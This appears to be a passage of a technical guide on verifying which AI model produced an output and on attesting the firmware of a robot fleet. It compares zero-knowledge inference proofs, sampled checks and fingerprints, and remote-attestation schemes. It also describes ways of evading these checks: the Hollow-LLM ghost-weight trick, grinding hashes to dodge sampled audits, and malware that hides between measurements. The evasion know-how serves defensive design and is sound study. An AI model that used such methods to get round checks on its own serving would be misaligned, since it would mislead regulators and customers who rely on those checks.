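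The verifier cannot do this calculation itself, because it doesn't have the weights. Many systems use a related procedure called *sumcheck*. Over several rounds of random challenges, the prover reduces a claim about the whole multiplication to two smaller claims, one about a random combination of the weights and one about a random combination of the layer's inputs. The verifier checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. The layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the proof moves backwards through the model, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. To avoid a live exchange, the prover obtains each challenge by hashing everything it has already committed to.

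The remaining steps are harder. *NanoZK* (2026), a design that proves a model layer by layer, identifies softmax, the activation functions and normalization as the parts that are hard to translate directly into equations. Softmax, for instance, uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. A common solution is a public table of permitted input-output pairs. The prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

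A subtler danger comes from the proof system's arithmetic, which uses remainders modulo a prime. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 equals 13. If a circuit checked only the remainders, a prover could replace 110 with 13 inside the model and every equation would still hold. Sable uses a prime close to 2^31, and Solberg calculates that a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, which leaves little room below the prime. Every equation in the system therefore has limits on the size of its terms, to rule out wrong results that have the right remainder.

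### FlashProve

Auditors could use this technique to check whether the model in service is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply, as *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the research organization FAR.AI, points out. Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype, and it released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* names EPFL, MIT and StarkWare as the collaborators' institutions.

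The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses some 16 or 17 billion. They started from a version of the weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits each, and converted the model to integer arithmetic. According to Solberg, who built the competing system Sable, a proof under the default policy covers this statement:

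*Given this window of text, the integer model with the committed weights ranks this token highest as the next one.*

The default proof therefore checks only one token of a reply. If the robot's model wrote each movement as seven tokens, a proof of one might cover the gripper but not the direction of travel. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, warns that checking part of a reply does not authenticate the rest. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the highest-ranked. Solberg adds that if someone cuts a reply short, it still passes as a shorter reply. For example, a plan to "drive forward two metres, then stop" could pass without the instruction to stop.

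Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits that Anthropic's technical report acknowledges. The window holds at most 1,024 tokens, and the model must be a mixture of experts. The model must also choose tokens deterministically, whereas most chatbots draw each token at random from the likely ones. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and its proving time might leak information about the weights.

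The commitment also supports only a limited number of proofs, at most 688,127 batches according to Solberg. At 24 requests per batch, the size in FlashProve's benchmark, that is about 16.5 million requests, which agrees with the roughly 16 million that Help Net Security reports. After that, the owner has to prepare the model again. If 10,000 robots shared one commitment, each could produce about 1,650 proofs.

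FlashProve has unusually strong mathematical support. It proves the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also includes a verifier written in Lean, with a proof that this verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. A second verifier, written in C++ for everyday use, has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and asks others to compare them. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next*, an unreviewed paper about a rival design, that the zero-knowledge property of batched proofs has no formal proof yet.

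A regulator with one disputed proof could run both verifiers, since the Lean version's slowness hardly matters for a single check. The program that makes the proofs deserves a separate audit, because a bug there could leave out some of the random masking and leak the weights while every proof still passes.

FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic does not maintain, and Ticong reports no announced plans to use it in the company's commercial services.

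### Sable and DeepProve

Sable covers more of each reply but does not hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| What a proof checks | One token by default | Every generated token and the rule for stopping |
| Random choice of tokens | Not checked | Checked against a seed fixed in advance |
| Longest context tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Models tested | One mixture of experts | Two dense models and one mixture of experts |
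| Secrecy of the weights | Protected | Lost after about 19,000 proofs |
| Support for the protocol | Lean proofs | Written proofs and software tests |

Each Sable proof discloses some combinations of the model's weights, and an observer who collected enough combinations could solve for the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Both descriptions in the table rest largely on Solberg's account, in which Solberg openly acknowledges where FlashProve is ahead.

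*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves all the tokens that a model generates for a prompt, and can divide the proving among several machines. The paper is on the programme of CCS 2026, a leading peer-reviewed security conference, whereas Song lists the FlashProve report as not peer reviewed. For a robot, proving the whole output matters more than the size of the largest model tested, because a partly proven movement is of little use to an investigator.

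### The model in the proof and the model in service

Most providers serve models in floating point, while FlashProve proves statements about an integer version. FlashProve compared each token in 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's top-ranked token. According to Ticong, no reply matched at every position.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original disagree about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of test texts and 9.4% in another. If each token in a 100-token reply had a 6.8% chance of differing, the chance of a complete match would be 0.932^100, or less than 1 in 1,000. This is only a rough estimate, because real replies may be more predictable than the test texts and the disagreements are probably not independent.

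The result shows that a customer cannot apply the exact check to replies from an ordinary server, because an honest provider would fail almost every time. A failure is therefore no evidence that the provider swapped the model. The figure does not measure how well the cryptography works, because the researchers scored the replies without running the full verification on them.

One way to close the gap is to accept tokens that come close to the integer model's first choice. Someone then has to set the tolerance, and Ticong notes that acceptance under such a policy does not establish how the text was generated. A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences may also let an operator manipulate the output. For example, if the model rates "advance" and "stop" almost equally, a dishonest operator could always choose "advance".

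The other way is to serve the integer model itself. Solberg wrote software that does this for Sable and produces exactly the numbers the proof covers. This is the better choice for a robot because it allows an exact answer to the regulator's question about 14:05. But the robot then runs a slightly different model from the one the manufacturer trained. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version picks the same next token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions.

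Such differences can be visible in behaviour. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the integer version of another model, Qwen3-32B, began 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original, though its score fell by less than two points. This change of style is harmless in a mathematics test, but nobody would have predicted it from the score, and a robot's driving style might change just as unexpectedly. The assessor should test and approve the integer version instead of assuming that results for the original carry over.

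### The Hollow-LLM attack

A proof ties an output to whatever weights the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can exploit this to sell a small model as a large one.

Each layer of a typical language model adds something to its input in two places:

X′ = X + attention(X) · W_O

X″ = X′ + feedforward(X′) · W₂

If the provider sets the matrices W_O and W₂ to zero, the layer returns its input unchanged. The provider could announce a 32-layer model, put a working 8-layer model inside it, and fill the other 24 layers with such *ghost weights*. The announced architecture and parameter count are genuine, and the proofs pass because the full calculation gives the stated output. But the provider knows that 24 layers do nothing and skips them when serving customers. Gong and colleagues also make a model look wider than it is by confining the useful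 numbers to a small part of each layer.

Gong and colleagues do not claim to have found a flaw in the proofs. A proof shows that certain equations hold, but those equations do not require the provider to do the work in the obvious way. The attack matters to customers who pay by model size and to regulators whose rules depend on the number of parameters. They found cryptocurrency companies that wrongly describe such proofs as confirming a model's size.

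For the robot fleet, whether the assessor tested the committed weights matters more than whether the model is hollow. A hollow model that passed the safety tests will behave as it did in them, but a full-sized model that nobody tested may behave differently from the tested model, and its proofs would be just as valid.

Gong and colleagues mention behavioural checks, comparison with a reference model and monitoring of the provider's hardware as possible countermeasures, but do not evaluate them. They limit their attack to private weights with no outside reference, which suggests that the simplest defence is to have someone other than the provider vouch for the commitment. Ticong likewise advises customers to get the model's identifier from an independent party they trust.

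The assessor is the obvious candidate because it already has the weight file. It can convert the file to integers with the manufacturer's published program, calculate the commitment and sign it. The conversion has to be deterministic, as it is in Sable. If the commitment uses random numbers to hide the weights, the manufacturer must also give the assessor those numbers. The assessor can also look for layers full of zeros, though a careful cheat would use ghost weights that are harder to spot.

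Song's remedy is to hide the architecture altogether, so that no customer relies on a public parameter count. Customers would instead trust an official model identifier, backed by published measurements of how detectable each kind of cheating would be. This helps buyers of a well-known model more than it helps the fleet's customers, who would still need someone to tell them which identifier belongs to the approved release.

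### Sampled checks

A provider can avoid proving the whole calculation by committing to all its intermediate results and letting the verifier check a random sample of them. The provider arranges the results in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, the provider reveals only the values along them, and the verifier recomputes those steps.

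If a fraction σ of the steps is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

A provider that runs a different model falsifies nearly every step, so a few samples catch it. A single altered step is harder to catch. According to Song, Lim and Yong's *Seal, then sample* (2026) divided a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 blocks and proved five of them, apparently two fixed and three random. One false block among the other 161 has a 3 in 161 chance of detection, or about 2%. If the provider falsifies one such block in each of 100 audited replies, the chance of catching it at least once is about 85%.

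So sampling suits an operator checking whether the fleet has switched to a different model, because the swap affects every output and the operator can check as often as it likes. But the regulator is investigating a single movement and cannot accept a 2% chance of finding the falsified step.

The provider must also have no control over the choice of samples. If the choice comes from hashing the provider's own commitment, the provider can change an irrelevant number, hash again and keep trying until the samples miss the false step. According to Song, each attempt to get a favourable sample in Lim and Yong's scheme takes about an eightieth of a second, so the scheme needs random numbers from an outside source that appear only after the commitment.

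Other methods compare fingerprints of the calculation. *TOPLOC*, from 2025, stores a short fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 new tokens. A verifier who has the same model runs the text through it once and checks that the values are close, which allows for ordinary differences between graphics processors. In the paper's tests, the method detected every changed model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. Those tests used known kinds of change, though, and a provider who studies the fingerprint might find others that it misses. A customer can't be the verifier because the check requires the model's weights, but the safety assessor has them.

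*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) takes techniques that hide a user's data from the provider and uses them to verify the provider as well. On Llama-2-7B, the same size as the robots' model, one of its protocols was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method. According to the paper, its protocols do not give the same guarantees as zero-knowledge proofs, and they resist many kinds of attack but not all.

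### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, claims to combine sampling with secrecy and ordinary floating-point serving. Nobody has reviewed the paper, and the tests are Song's own.

In this design, the provider commits to its real weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens. The model runs as usual while the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of calculation. Afterwards, the prover has to justify randomly selected blocks. The circuit recalculates each one from the recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if rounding could explain the difference. Because every block starts from recorded values, rounding differences don't build up across the model as they do between an integer model and a floating-point one.

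Song also raises a problem with integer proofs. If an honest provider sometimes cannot produce a proof because the two versions of the model disagree, each failure depends on hidden values in the calculation. An observer who collects enough failures learns something about those values, even if the successful proofs conceal them completely.

The sample sizes follow from the formula above. If half of the work is bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 1 in 2^105. Song allows for a provider that makes 2^64 attempts, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 2^41. Three groups of steps need 105 samples each, or 315 in all. Catching a provider that falsifies only a tenth of the work raises the total to 2,073.

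With the default of 315, a provider can therefore skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song acknowledges this but argues that providers who cut costs usually do so wholesale, such as by sending a whole request to a cheaper model. That argument applies to providers trying to save money, but someone who wants a robot to ignore a person in the aisle needs to change only one command. The paper expressly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full calculation. It also excludes some contrived shortcuts that would save most of the work on a long prompt.

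The experiments are at an early stage. Complete proofs with the full number of samples exist for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but Song used only a handful of samples for a 4-billion-parameter one. The test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component, disclosed parts of the weights and did not tie the calculation to the text the model returned. The proof assistant Lean has checked a large part of the protocol, but not the link between the abstract rules and the software that builds the circuits. The newest version, used for the proofs on the two smaller models, still lacks a full proof of the zero-knowledge property. An operator should wait for independent review before relying on any of this work.

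### Applying this to the robot's model

FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next all worked with language models. The fleet's model takes in camera images and produces movements, which changes the requirements.

Images use up the context quickly. A model that divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 14-pixel squares gets 256 tokens from it, so images from three cameras take 768 of FlashProve's 1,024 tokens and leave 256 for instructions and memory. The part of the network that processes images also needs an integer version and a circuit. Some robot models start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps. A proof for such a model has to cover every step and use a random seed fixed beforehand. Otherwise, the operator could try seeds until one produced the movement they wanted.

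FlashProve cannot handle the 7-billion-parameter model if it is dense, meaning that it uses all its weights every time. Sable can handle dense models, but about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal weights that the manufacturer wants to keep secret. The manufacturer could still give a regulator a few Sable proofs under a confidentiality agreement.

The regulator may not need a proof if the robot runs an exact integer model, because the assessor can load the approved weights, feed in the recorded image and check whether the model outputs the same command.

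Either way, the robot must have kept a record of the exact input to the model, including the standing instructions, any saved notes and the random seed, and of the command that the model issued. The robot should hash these as it acts and have its TPM sign the hashes at short intervals, with a counter that shows whether any are missing. Otherwise, after the injury, an operator could search for a picture that leads the approved model to choose the harmful movement, and present a valid proof about that picture instead of the robot's actual input.

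## Choosing how often the machine must report and what a missed report means

Signed records help an investigator after an injury, but the operator would rather find an altered robot before it hurts anyone. Suppose the motor board measures its firmware at 10:00 and again at 10:05. An intruder could install firmware without the speed limit at 10:01, drive the robot through an aisle too fast, and restore the approved firmware at 10:03. Both measurements would match the reference value.

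Engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who makes a city's electricity meters report false consumption all day, then restores the proper software just before the daily check.

An intruder who leaves before each measurement can escape detection even if every report uses a fresh nonce. A zero-knowledge proof does not prevent this either, because it relies on the same measurement. zRA's published challenges make this evasion easier if they appear at regular times, because the intruder then knows when to leave.

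### The chance of catching a short visit

Let T be the time between measurements and d the time that altered software stays on the robot. A fresh signature on an old start-up hash does not count as a measurement.

If the intruder knows the schedule and stays for a time d shorter than the interval T between measurements, the chance of detection is 0, because the intruder can arrive just after one measurement and leave before the next.

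If the schedule is fixed but the intruder doesn't know it, the wait from the start of the visit to the next measurement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The robot measures the altered software if this wait is shorter than d. The probability of this is d/T, or 1 if d is longer than T.

The robot could also measure itself at random moments that are T apart on average. If we divide the visit into n short slices, each has a d/(nT) chance of containing a measurement. The chance that no slice contains a measurement is (1 − d/(nT))^n, which approaches e^(−d/T) as the slices get shorter. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − e^(−d/T).

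| Schedule | Chance of detection | For d = 2 and T = 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known to the intruder | 0 if d is shorter than T | 0 |
| Fixed, unknown to the intruder | d/T, at most 1 | 0.40 |
| Random, with mean interval T | 1 − e^(−d/T) | 0.33 |

The random schedule is the better choice, even though its occasional long gaps make it less effective than a fixed schedule the intruder doesn't know. An intruder who sees three reports arrive five minutes apart can work out the fixed schedule and avoid the measurements, so the chance of a measurement during a two-minute intrusion drops from 0.40 to 0. Watching a random schedule doesn't help, because the chance of a measurement in the next two minutes is 0.33 regardless of when the last one happened.

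About 5% of the random gaps are longer than 15 minutes, or about 14 per robot per day. An operator may want to rule these out by limiting the interval, but limits help the intruder. If the robot picks each interval uniformly at random between 1 and 9 minutes, the average is still 5. But an intruder who starts just after a measurement then has one safe minute, and the chance of catching a two-minute visit falls to 1 in 8.

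Random measurements are likely to catch an intruder who keeps coming back. The chance that ten visits of two minutes each all go undetected is e^(−4), or about 2%. A single quick attack is much harder to catch this way. If the altered firmware needs only two seconds to drive the robot into someone, the chance that a measurement falls within those two seconds is less than 1%.

A small controller that measured its memory often enough to catch malware before it left would have little time for its main task. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues assume that the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, act and leave. Measuring 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second at 8 MHz, so a processor that left at most a million cycles between measurements would spend at least 78% of its time measuring. Malware that only has to switch one output on or off could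 be even faster.

### Measurements that the robot starts itself

A random schedule is useless if malware can detect that a measurement is about to start. When the verifier requests each measurement over the network, malware on the robot can detect the request and erase itself before the measurement begins. The robot therefore has to start the measurement itself, at a time its ordinary software cannot predict.

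Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, designed such a scheme for small devices. At each scheduled time t, protected code hashes the memory and creates a record:

record = t, H(memory), MAC(K, t ‖ H(memory))

The last item is an authentication code, which nobody can compute without the secret key K, so the device can keep its records in ordinary memory. Malware can delete or change them but cannot forge replacements, and a missing record is a reason for suspicion.

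The verifier collects the records later, so the device can measure itself more often than it reports. If a robot measures itself every 5 minutes and the verifier collects the records every hour, the robot needs room for 12 records. The 5-minute interval determines the chance of detecting a brief compromise, and the one-hour interval determines how long the operator may wait to learn of it. A variant of ERASMUS also lets the verifier request a fresh measurement when an old record isn't enough, such as just before a software update.

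To keep the schedule secret, the protected code can calculate each interval with a random-number generator seeded with K. Other software must not be able to read the timer. A verifier that also has K can work out when each record was due and notice if one is missing.

The device also needs a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise, malware could wait for a measurement, delete the record, set the clock back and remove itself. The device would then measure its clean memory at what appeared to be the scheduled time, and the new record would fill the gap.

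In the journal version, *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement* (2018), the changes to a small MSP430 microcontroller increased its registers by 13% and its logic blocks by 14%. Attestation on request needed the same changes. On a faster 1 GHz board, measuring 10 MB took 285.6 milliseconds, but handing over stored records took 0.015 milliseconds. An attacker therefore can't keep the device busy by sending it false requests for records.

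The scheme needs one change for the robot fleet, because anyone who holds K to check the records can also forge them. An operator with K could invent a clean history for the customer. Carpent and colleagues note that digital signatures could replace the authentication codes, though each measurement would then take more computation.

*SeED* (2017) also has the device schedule its own measurements, but the device sends each result to the verifier instead of storing it for collection. According to Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, SeED needs read-only memory, memory protection, a real-time clock and a trigger that starts the attestation. A robot has enough storage to do both, so it can send each result immediately to reveal problems sooner and keep a copy in case the network fails.

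### Recording the last change

A device can close the gap for its program memory, the memory from which the processor runs its code, by recording when that memory last changed. RATA, designed by De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, adds a small circuit that detects each write to this memory and records the time where no software can alter it. The signed report includes this record, so the verifier can compare it with the time of the last authorized update. Erasing malware also writes to program memory, so an intruder cannot remove it without changing the recorded time.

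Many small controllers have no reliable clock, so a second version of RATA uses the verifier's challenges as time marks. Suppose the verifier sends challenge A at 09:00, just after an authorized update, and the circuit stores A. Nothing changes before challenge B at 09:05, so the stored value remains A. An intruder alters the firmware at 09:07 and restores it at 09:09. When challenge C arrives at 09:10, the circuit replaces A with C. The report then contains C, which shows that the memory changed after the 09:05 report, although not exactly when.

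The device must check that each challenge comes from the verifier. Otherwise, an intruder could send challenge A again after the attack and restore the old mark. The verifier must also never reuse a challenge.

RATA needs little extra hardware. The version with a clock adds 1.4% to the chip's registers and logic blocks, and the version without a clock adds less than 5%. These figures include the attestation design that RATA builds on. RATA also makes most reports faster. If nothing has changed since the last full measurement, the device only has to authenticate the 32-byte record, which takes about a tenth as long as measuring 4 KB and would save even more time with a larger memory.

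RATA also helps against malware that moves from robot to robot to evade checks. Suppose the firmware on three robots last changed at 02:00, 02:05 and 02:10, and the verifier challenges them at 09:00, 09:01 and 09:02. If all three reports pass, all three robots had approved firmware from 02:10 to 09:00, so the malware could not have been on any of them during that time.

The circuit does not monitor data memory, so an intruder who raises a speed limit stored there leaves no mark. The circuit also records every restart as a change. This helps detect someone who rewrites the firmware through a cable, because they have to restart the board, but the verifier needs a list of expected restarts to compare with the marks. The design assumes that nobody alters the hardware, so it offers little protection against an operator with time and tools.

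*CASU* (2022) goes further by blocking every change to program memory, except authorized updates, while the device is running. For a motor board that could injure someone within seconds, blocking a change is better than reporting it afterwards. Both designs need a modified processor, so they are options for the next generation of robots, not the 10,000 already in service.

The Linux computer can get part of the same benefit from its TPM. If IMA measures every program before it runs, an intruder who starts an unapproved program at 10:01 and deletes it at 10:03 leaves its hash in the register until the next restart. A TPM 2.0 quote contains a restart counter, so the verifier can see whether a restart has cleared the register. But an intruder who takes over an approved program in memory leaves no entry.

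### Noticing that a robot has been away

Like LICAPA's timestamps, heartbeats can reveal that a robot was offline while someone opened it, even if it later returns with approved software. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) built a protocol on this idea called *DARPA* (Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks), which is unrelated to the US defence agency.

At regular intervals, every device sends its neighbours a signed heartbeat containing the current time. The neighbours check it, log it and pass it on. The verifier later collects the logs and looks for gaps. A thief who extracts a device's key can forge its heartbeats from then on, but the other devices will already have logged that device's absence.

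The longest absence that leaves no gap is

heartbeat interval + 2 × clock difference + message delay.

A device can be away unnoticed for longest when it sends one heartbeat as early as the others will accept it and the next as late as possible. With heartbeats every 300 seconds, clocks that differ by up to 1 second and a message delay of up to 13 seconds, a robot could be away unnoticed for at most 315 seconds. The interval between heartbeats has to be short enough that nobody can extract a key during such an absence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite several hours to weeks for attacks that open up a chip, but a technician who attacks a memory module instead may need much less time.

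Each device needs read-only memory for the protocol's code, memory protection for its keys and a clock that software cannot change. Without that clock, malware could turn back neighbouring devices' clocks so that they accept late heartbeats. In simulations with 1,000 devices on slow radio links, one round of heartbeats took about 13 seconds. The time grew in proportion to the number of devices, so 10,000 robots on one such network might need more than two minutes per round. But robots in separate warehouses would not need to log each other.

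DARPA can detect the capture of devices as long as at least one remains uncaptured, since that device keeps an accurate log. It fails if every device is captured, which is a serious limitation when the customer suspects the operator, who has the keys to the whole warehouse. With the most compact version of the protocol, the verifier learns only whether any device was absent at any time. In a large fleet some robot is always being repaired, so the operator would need the longer version, which identifies the absent robot.

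### Measuring without stopping the motors

The motor board runs its control loop 1,000 times a second. Carpent and colleagues report that measuring 10 KB of memory can take 7 seconds on an 8 MHz device. In that time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 7 metres and miss 7,000 cycles of the control loop.

If the control loop can interrupt the measurement instead of waiting for it to finish, malware can use the interruptions to hide. For example, suppose the measuring code reads the memory from the first address to the last, and malware is in the second half. When the code has finished the first half, the malware interrupts it, copies itself there and restores the second half, so the measuring code reads only approved bytes. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced APEX, warns that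 TrustLite, an earlier design that allows interrupts, is exposed to such attacks. VRASED prevents them by keeping the memory unchanged during the measurement, so the motor loop has to wait.

Measuring the motor board only while the robot is parked avoids the delay, but an intruder then knows that nothing will measure the firmware while the robot is driving. This schedule makes more sense on a board that also records the last change to its firmware, because the measurement at the charging dock then covers the whole trip.

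Carpent and colleagues would let a device abandon a measurement when something urgent comes up. In the 2017 version, the device can repeat it at the end of a longer window. But malware could abandon every measurement and claim to be busy, so in the 2018 version they suggest that the verifier accept only a limited number of missing measurements in a row. If a robot measures itself every 5 minutes and may skip three times, an intruder can go at least 15 minutes without being measured.

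RATA describes SMARM, which allows interruptions but makes them less useful to malware. SMARM divides the memory into blocks and measures them in a secret random order. The control loop can run between blocks but not while one is being measured. Malware that stays in one place will be measured, so it can escape only by moving between measurements, without knowing which block comes next. If there are 64 blocks and it moves to a random one each time, its chance of escaping a full pass is (63/64)^64, or about 36%. Ten passes reduce this to less than 1 in 20,000 but take ten times as much work.

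RATA's short report seems to avoid the conflict, and the RATA paper describes it as better suited to safety-critical work than the alternatives. At a tenth of half a second, the report still takes about 50 milliseconds, or 50 turns of the motor loop. A faster processor would shorten the delay, and a spare core, as in RealSWATT, would avoid it. Whoever chooses the board should compare its longest delay during attestation with the motor loop's deadline, since the average delay is a poor measure of safety.

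Measurements can also be staggered so that the robots in one warehouse do not all pause together. Carpent and colleagues suggest this for groups in which some devices must always be available.

### When a report does not arrive

If each of the 10,000 robots reports every 5 minutes, the verifier should receive 288 reports per robot per day, or 2.88 million in all. If the network loses 0.1% of them, 2,880 go missing each day, about two a minute. Even if an intruder stopped one robot from reporting that day, staff who investigated every alarm would find 2,880 harmless alarms for each real one, and would soon stop investigating them.

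Waiting for several misses in a row removes nearly all false alarms if the losses are independent. The chance of losing three particular reports in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

| Misses in a row before an alarm | False alarms per day | Time from silence to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2,880 | Up to 5 minutes |
| Two | About 3 | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Three | About 0.003, or one a year | 10 to 15 minutes |

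Real losses are rarely independent, because a robot may spend ten minutes behind a metal rack or an access point may fail. Suppose the network still loses 0.1% of reports overall, but each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 2,880 daily misses then form about 1,440 runs, and a quarter of these last for at least three reports, so the operator gets 360 false alarms a day instead of one a year. An operator should record several weeks of real losses before choosing how many misses trigger an alarm.

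Grouping the alarms also helps. If 200 robots on the same access point stop reporting at the same time, the likely cause is the access point, and one technician can check it. But an intruder could switch off the access point to hide one altered robot among the 200.

Stored measurements make these cases easier to tell apart. When the connection returns, each robot sends the records it made during the outage. A robot that was only out of range has a complete set, while a gap means the robot didn't measure itself, was switched off or lost the records. A network failure can't cause such a gap, so the verifier can allow for late messages and still apply a strict rule to missing records. DARPA's logs are more ambiguous because, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, a lost message can look like an absent device.

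### What the robot should do in the meantime

Stored records only help after the connection returns. Until then, the operator has to decide what a silent robot may do.

The verifier should first request the missing report again, if possible over another route such as a mobile network. This takes almost no effort and resolves most cases where a single report is lost.

If the robot stops reporting, it can slow down and keep working. The energy of a collision is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing from 1 to 0.3 metres per second cuts that energy by 91%. Travel then takes more than three times as long.

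A gate can also refuse a robot that has no recent approval, and a server can stop renewing the key that decrypts the robot's model. Wegscheider and colleagues describe a local version, AutoCert, in which a TPM makes a key unavailable as soon as the robot's measured state changes. This protects the key without a network connection, but only against changes that the TPM registers record.

A safe stop gives staff the most protection from a moving robot, but attackers can abuse it more easily than any other response. If every robot stops after three missed reports, anyone who can jam the warehouse's radio for 15 minutes can halt the fleet without breaking any cryptography or touching a robot. A stopped robot can also be a hazard if it blocks a fire exit or is carrying a load up a ramp. DARPA leaves denial of service out of scope because it assumes an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed, which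 may not be true of someone trying to extort money from a warehouse.

Ignoring missed reports is no better, because an intruder could then alter a robot and block its reports indefinitely. A gradual response limits both kinds of abuse. One possible policy for the fleet is:

| Time since the last approved report | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 minutes | The verifier tries again and the robot works normally |
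| 15 minutes | The robot slows to 0.3 metres per second and gates refuse it |
| 1 hour | The robot drives to a charging dock and reports by cable |
| No valid report at the dock | The robot stays parked until a technician has examined it |

The cable keeps a jammer from permanently shutting down the fleet. Jamming would still slow the whole warehouse, so the operator also needs a way to locate the transmitter.

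The robot must enforce these limits itself, because an order to slow down cannot reach it through a jammed network. The timer could run on the motor board, since an intruder may control the Linux computer. The verifier would send a signed approval after each good report, and the motor board would reduce the speed when the latest approval is too old. Each approval would have to include a fresh number from the motor board so that an intruder couldn't replay an old one. If the motor firmware itself may have been altered, the robot needs a separate safety controller that can cut power to the motors.

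The operator should respond faster to a report containing an unapproved hash than to a missing one. A jammer cannot produce the root of trust's signature, so immediately stopping the robot that sent the report is reasonable. But the operator should limit how many robots can stop automatically. If the manufacturer releases an update and forgets to add its hash to the approved list, all 10,000 robots will fail the check within minutes. When more than, say, 2% of the fleet fails within an hour, the rest could slow down while a person looks for the cause.

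Another reason for the customer to insist on stored records is that an operator could unplug the access point, run faster, unapproved firmware during a busy night, and call it a network failure. The contract should therefore treat an outage as harmless only if every robot later delivers a complete set of records covering it.

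## Working out the cost of frequent proofs

Each robot reports every 5 minutes, or 288 times a day. A report can be a signature over measurements, a zero-knowledge proof about a measurement, or a proof that the model computed a decision correctly. Signing takes almost no computation, but proving the model's decisions would take a data centre.

### Signatures and proofs on small computers

Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh published zRA's costs in 2024, for a 20-level tree. The last two columns below apply their figures to the five-minute schedule.

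| Computer | Time per proof | Energy per proof | Share of each 5 minutes | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi Zero 2W | 21.8 s | 14.46 J | 7% | 1.2 Wh |
| Asus Tinker Board | 11.9 s | 53.08 J | 4% | 4.2 Wh |
| Laptop (Intel Core i5) | 0.6 s | 0.479 J | 0.2% | 0.04 Wh |

The first figures come from the paper's tables, which its running text contradicts. For example, the text lists the laptop's time for the largest proof as less than 4 milliseconds, but the table lists it as 0.77 seconds. The laptop's energy figure is also doubtful, because it implies an average of 0.8 watts, while a laptop processor under load usually draws tens of watts. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh estimated that figure with software but measured the two boards' energy use with a USB meter.

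On the Pi, calculating the circuit's intermediate values takes 11.2 of the 21.8 seconds, and generating the proof itself takes the other 10.6. Measuring the robot's memory takes extra time. The fleet's 31-level tree would raise the total to about 24 seconds.

Ten thousand Pis would use 11.6 kWh a day for their proofs, or about $3 of electricity at 25 cents per kWh. Processor time matters more, because each Pi would spend an hour and three quarters a day on proofs. A warehouse robot's Linux computer has to run a 7-billion-parameter model, so it is probably closer in speed to the laptop and could make the proof in about a second at low priority. The Pi is a better guide for a fleet of simpler machines.

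The same paper lists two earlier schemes that do not use zkSNARKs. SCRAPS takes 1.07 seconds on a Cortex-M33, a microcontroller much slower than the Pi's processor. PROVE takes 4.6 milliseconds on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. Checking one report takes 55.4 milliseconds with SCRAPS, about 7 with PROVE and less than 1 with zRA. Checking the fleet's 2.88 million daily reports would therefore take about 44 hours of processor time with SCRAPS, about 5.6 hours with PROVE and less than 48 minutes with zRA.

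So the verifier would need about two fewer processor cores with zRA than with SCRAPS, but 10,000 Pis would spend a total of 17,400 hours a day making the proofs. That makes zRA a poor choice for an operator that checks its own fleet.

A plain signature uses even less energy. In *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures*, Gillot, Buchanan and Tehrani (2026) found that generating a key for ECDSA, a common signature scheme, took 0.146 seconds and 0.049 joules on a Raspberry Pi Zero. Signing involves a similar calculation, so 288 signatures a day would take about 14 joules, compared with 4,164 joules for zRA's proofs. The two teams may have measured energy differently, so the ratio of 300 is approximate.

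Both methods send about the same amount of data over the network. A zRA proof is about 805 bytes. An ECDSA signature is 64 bytes, but the measurements and certificates might bring the report to 1 KB.

### Newer software and newer processors

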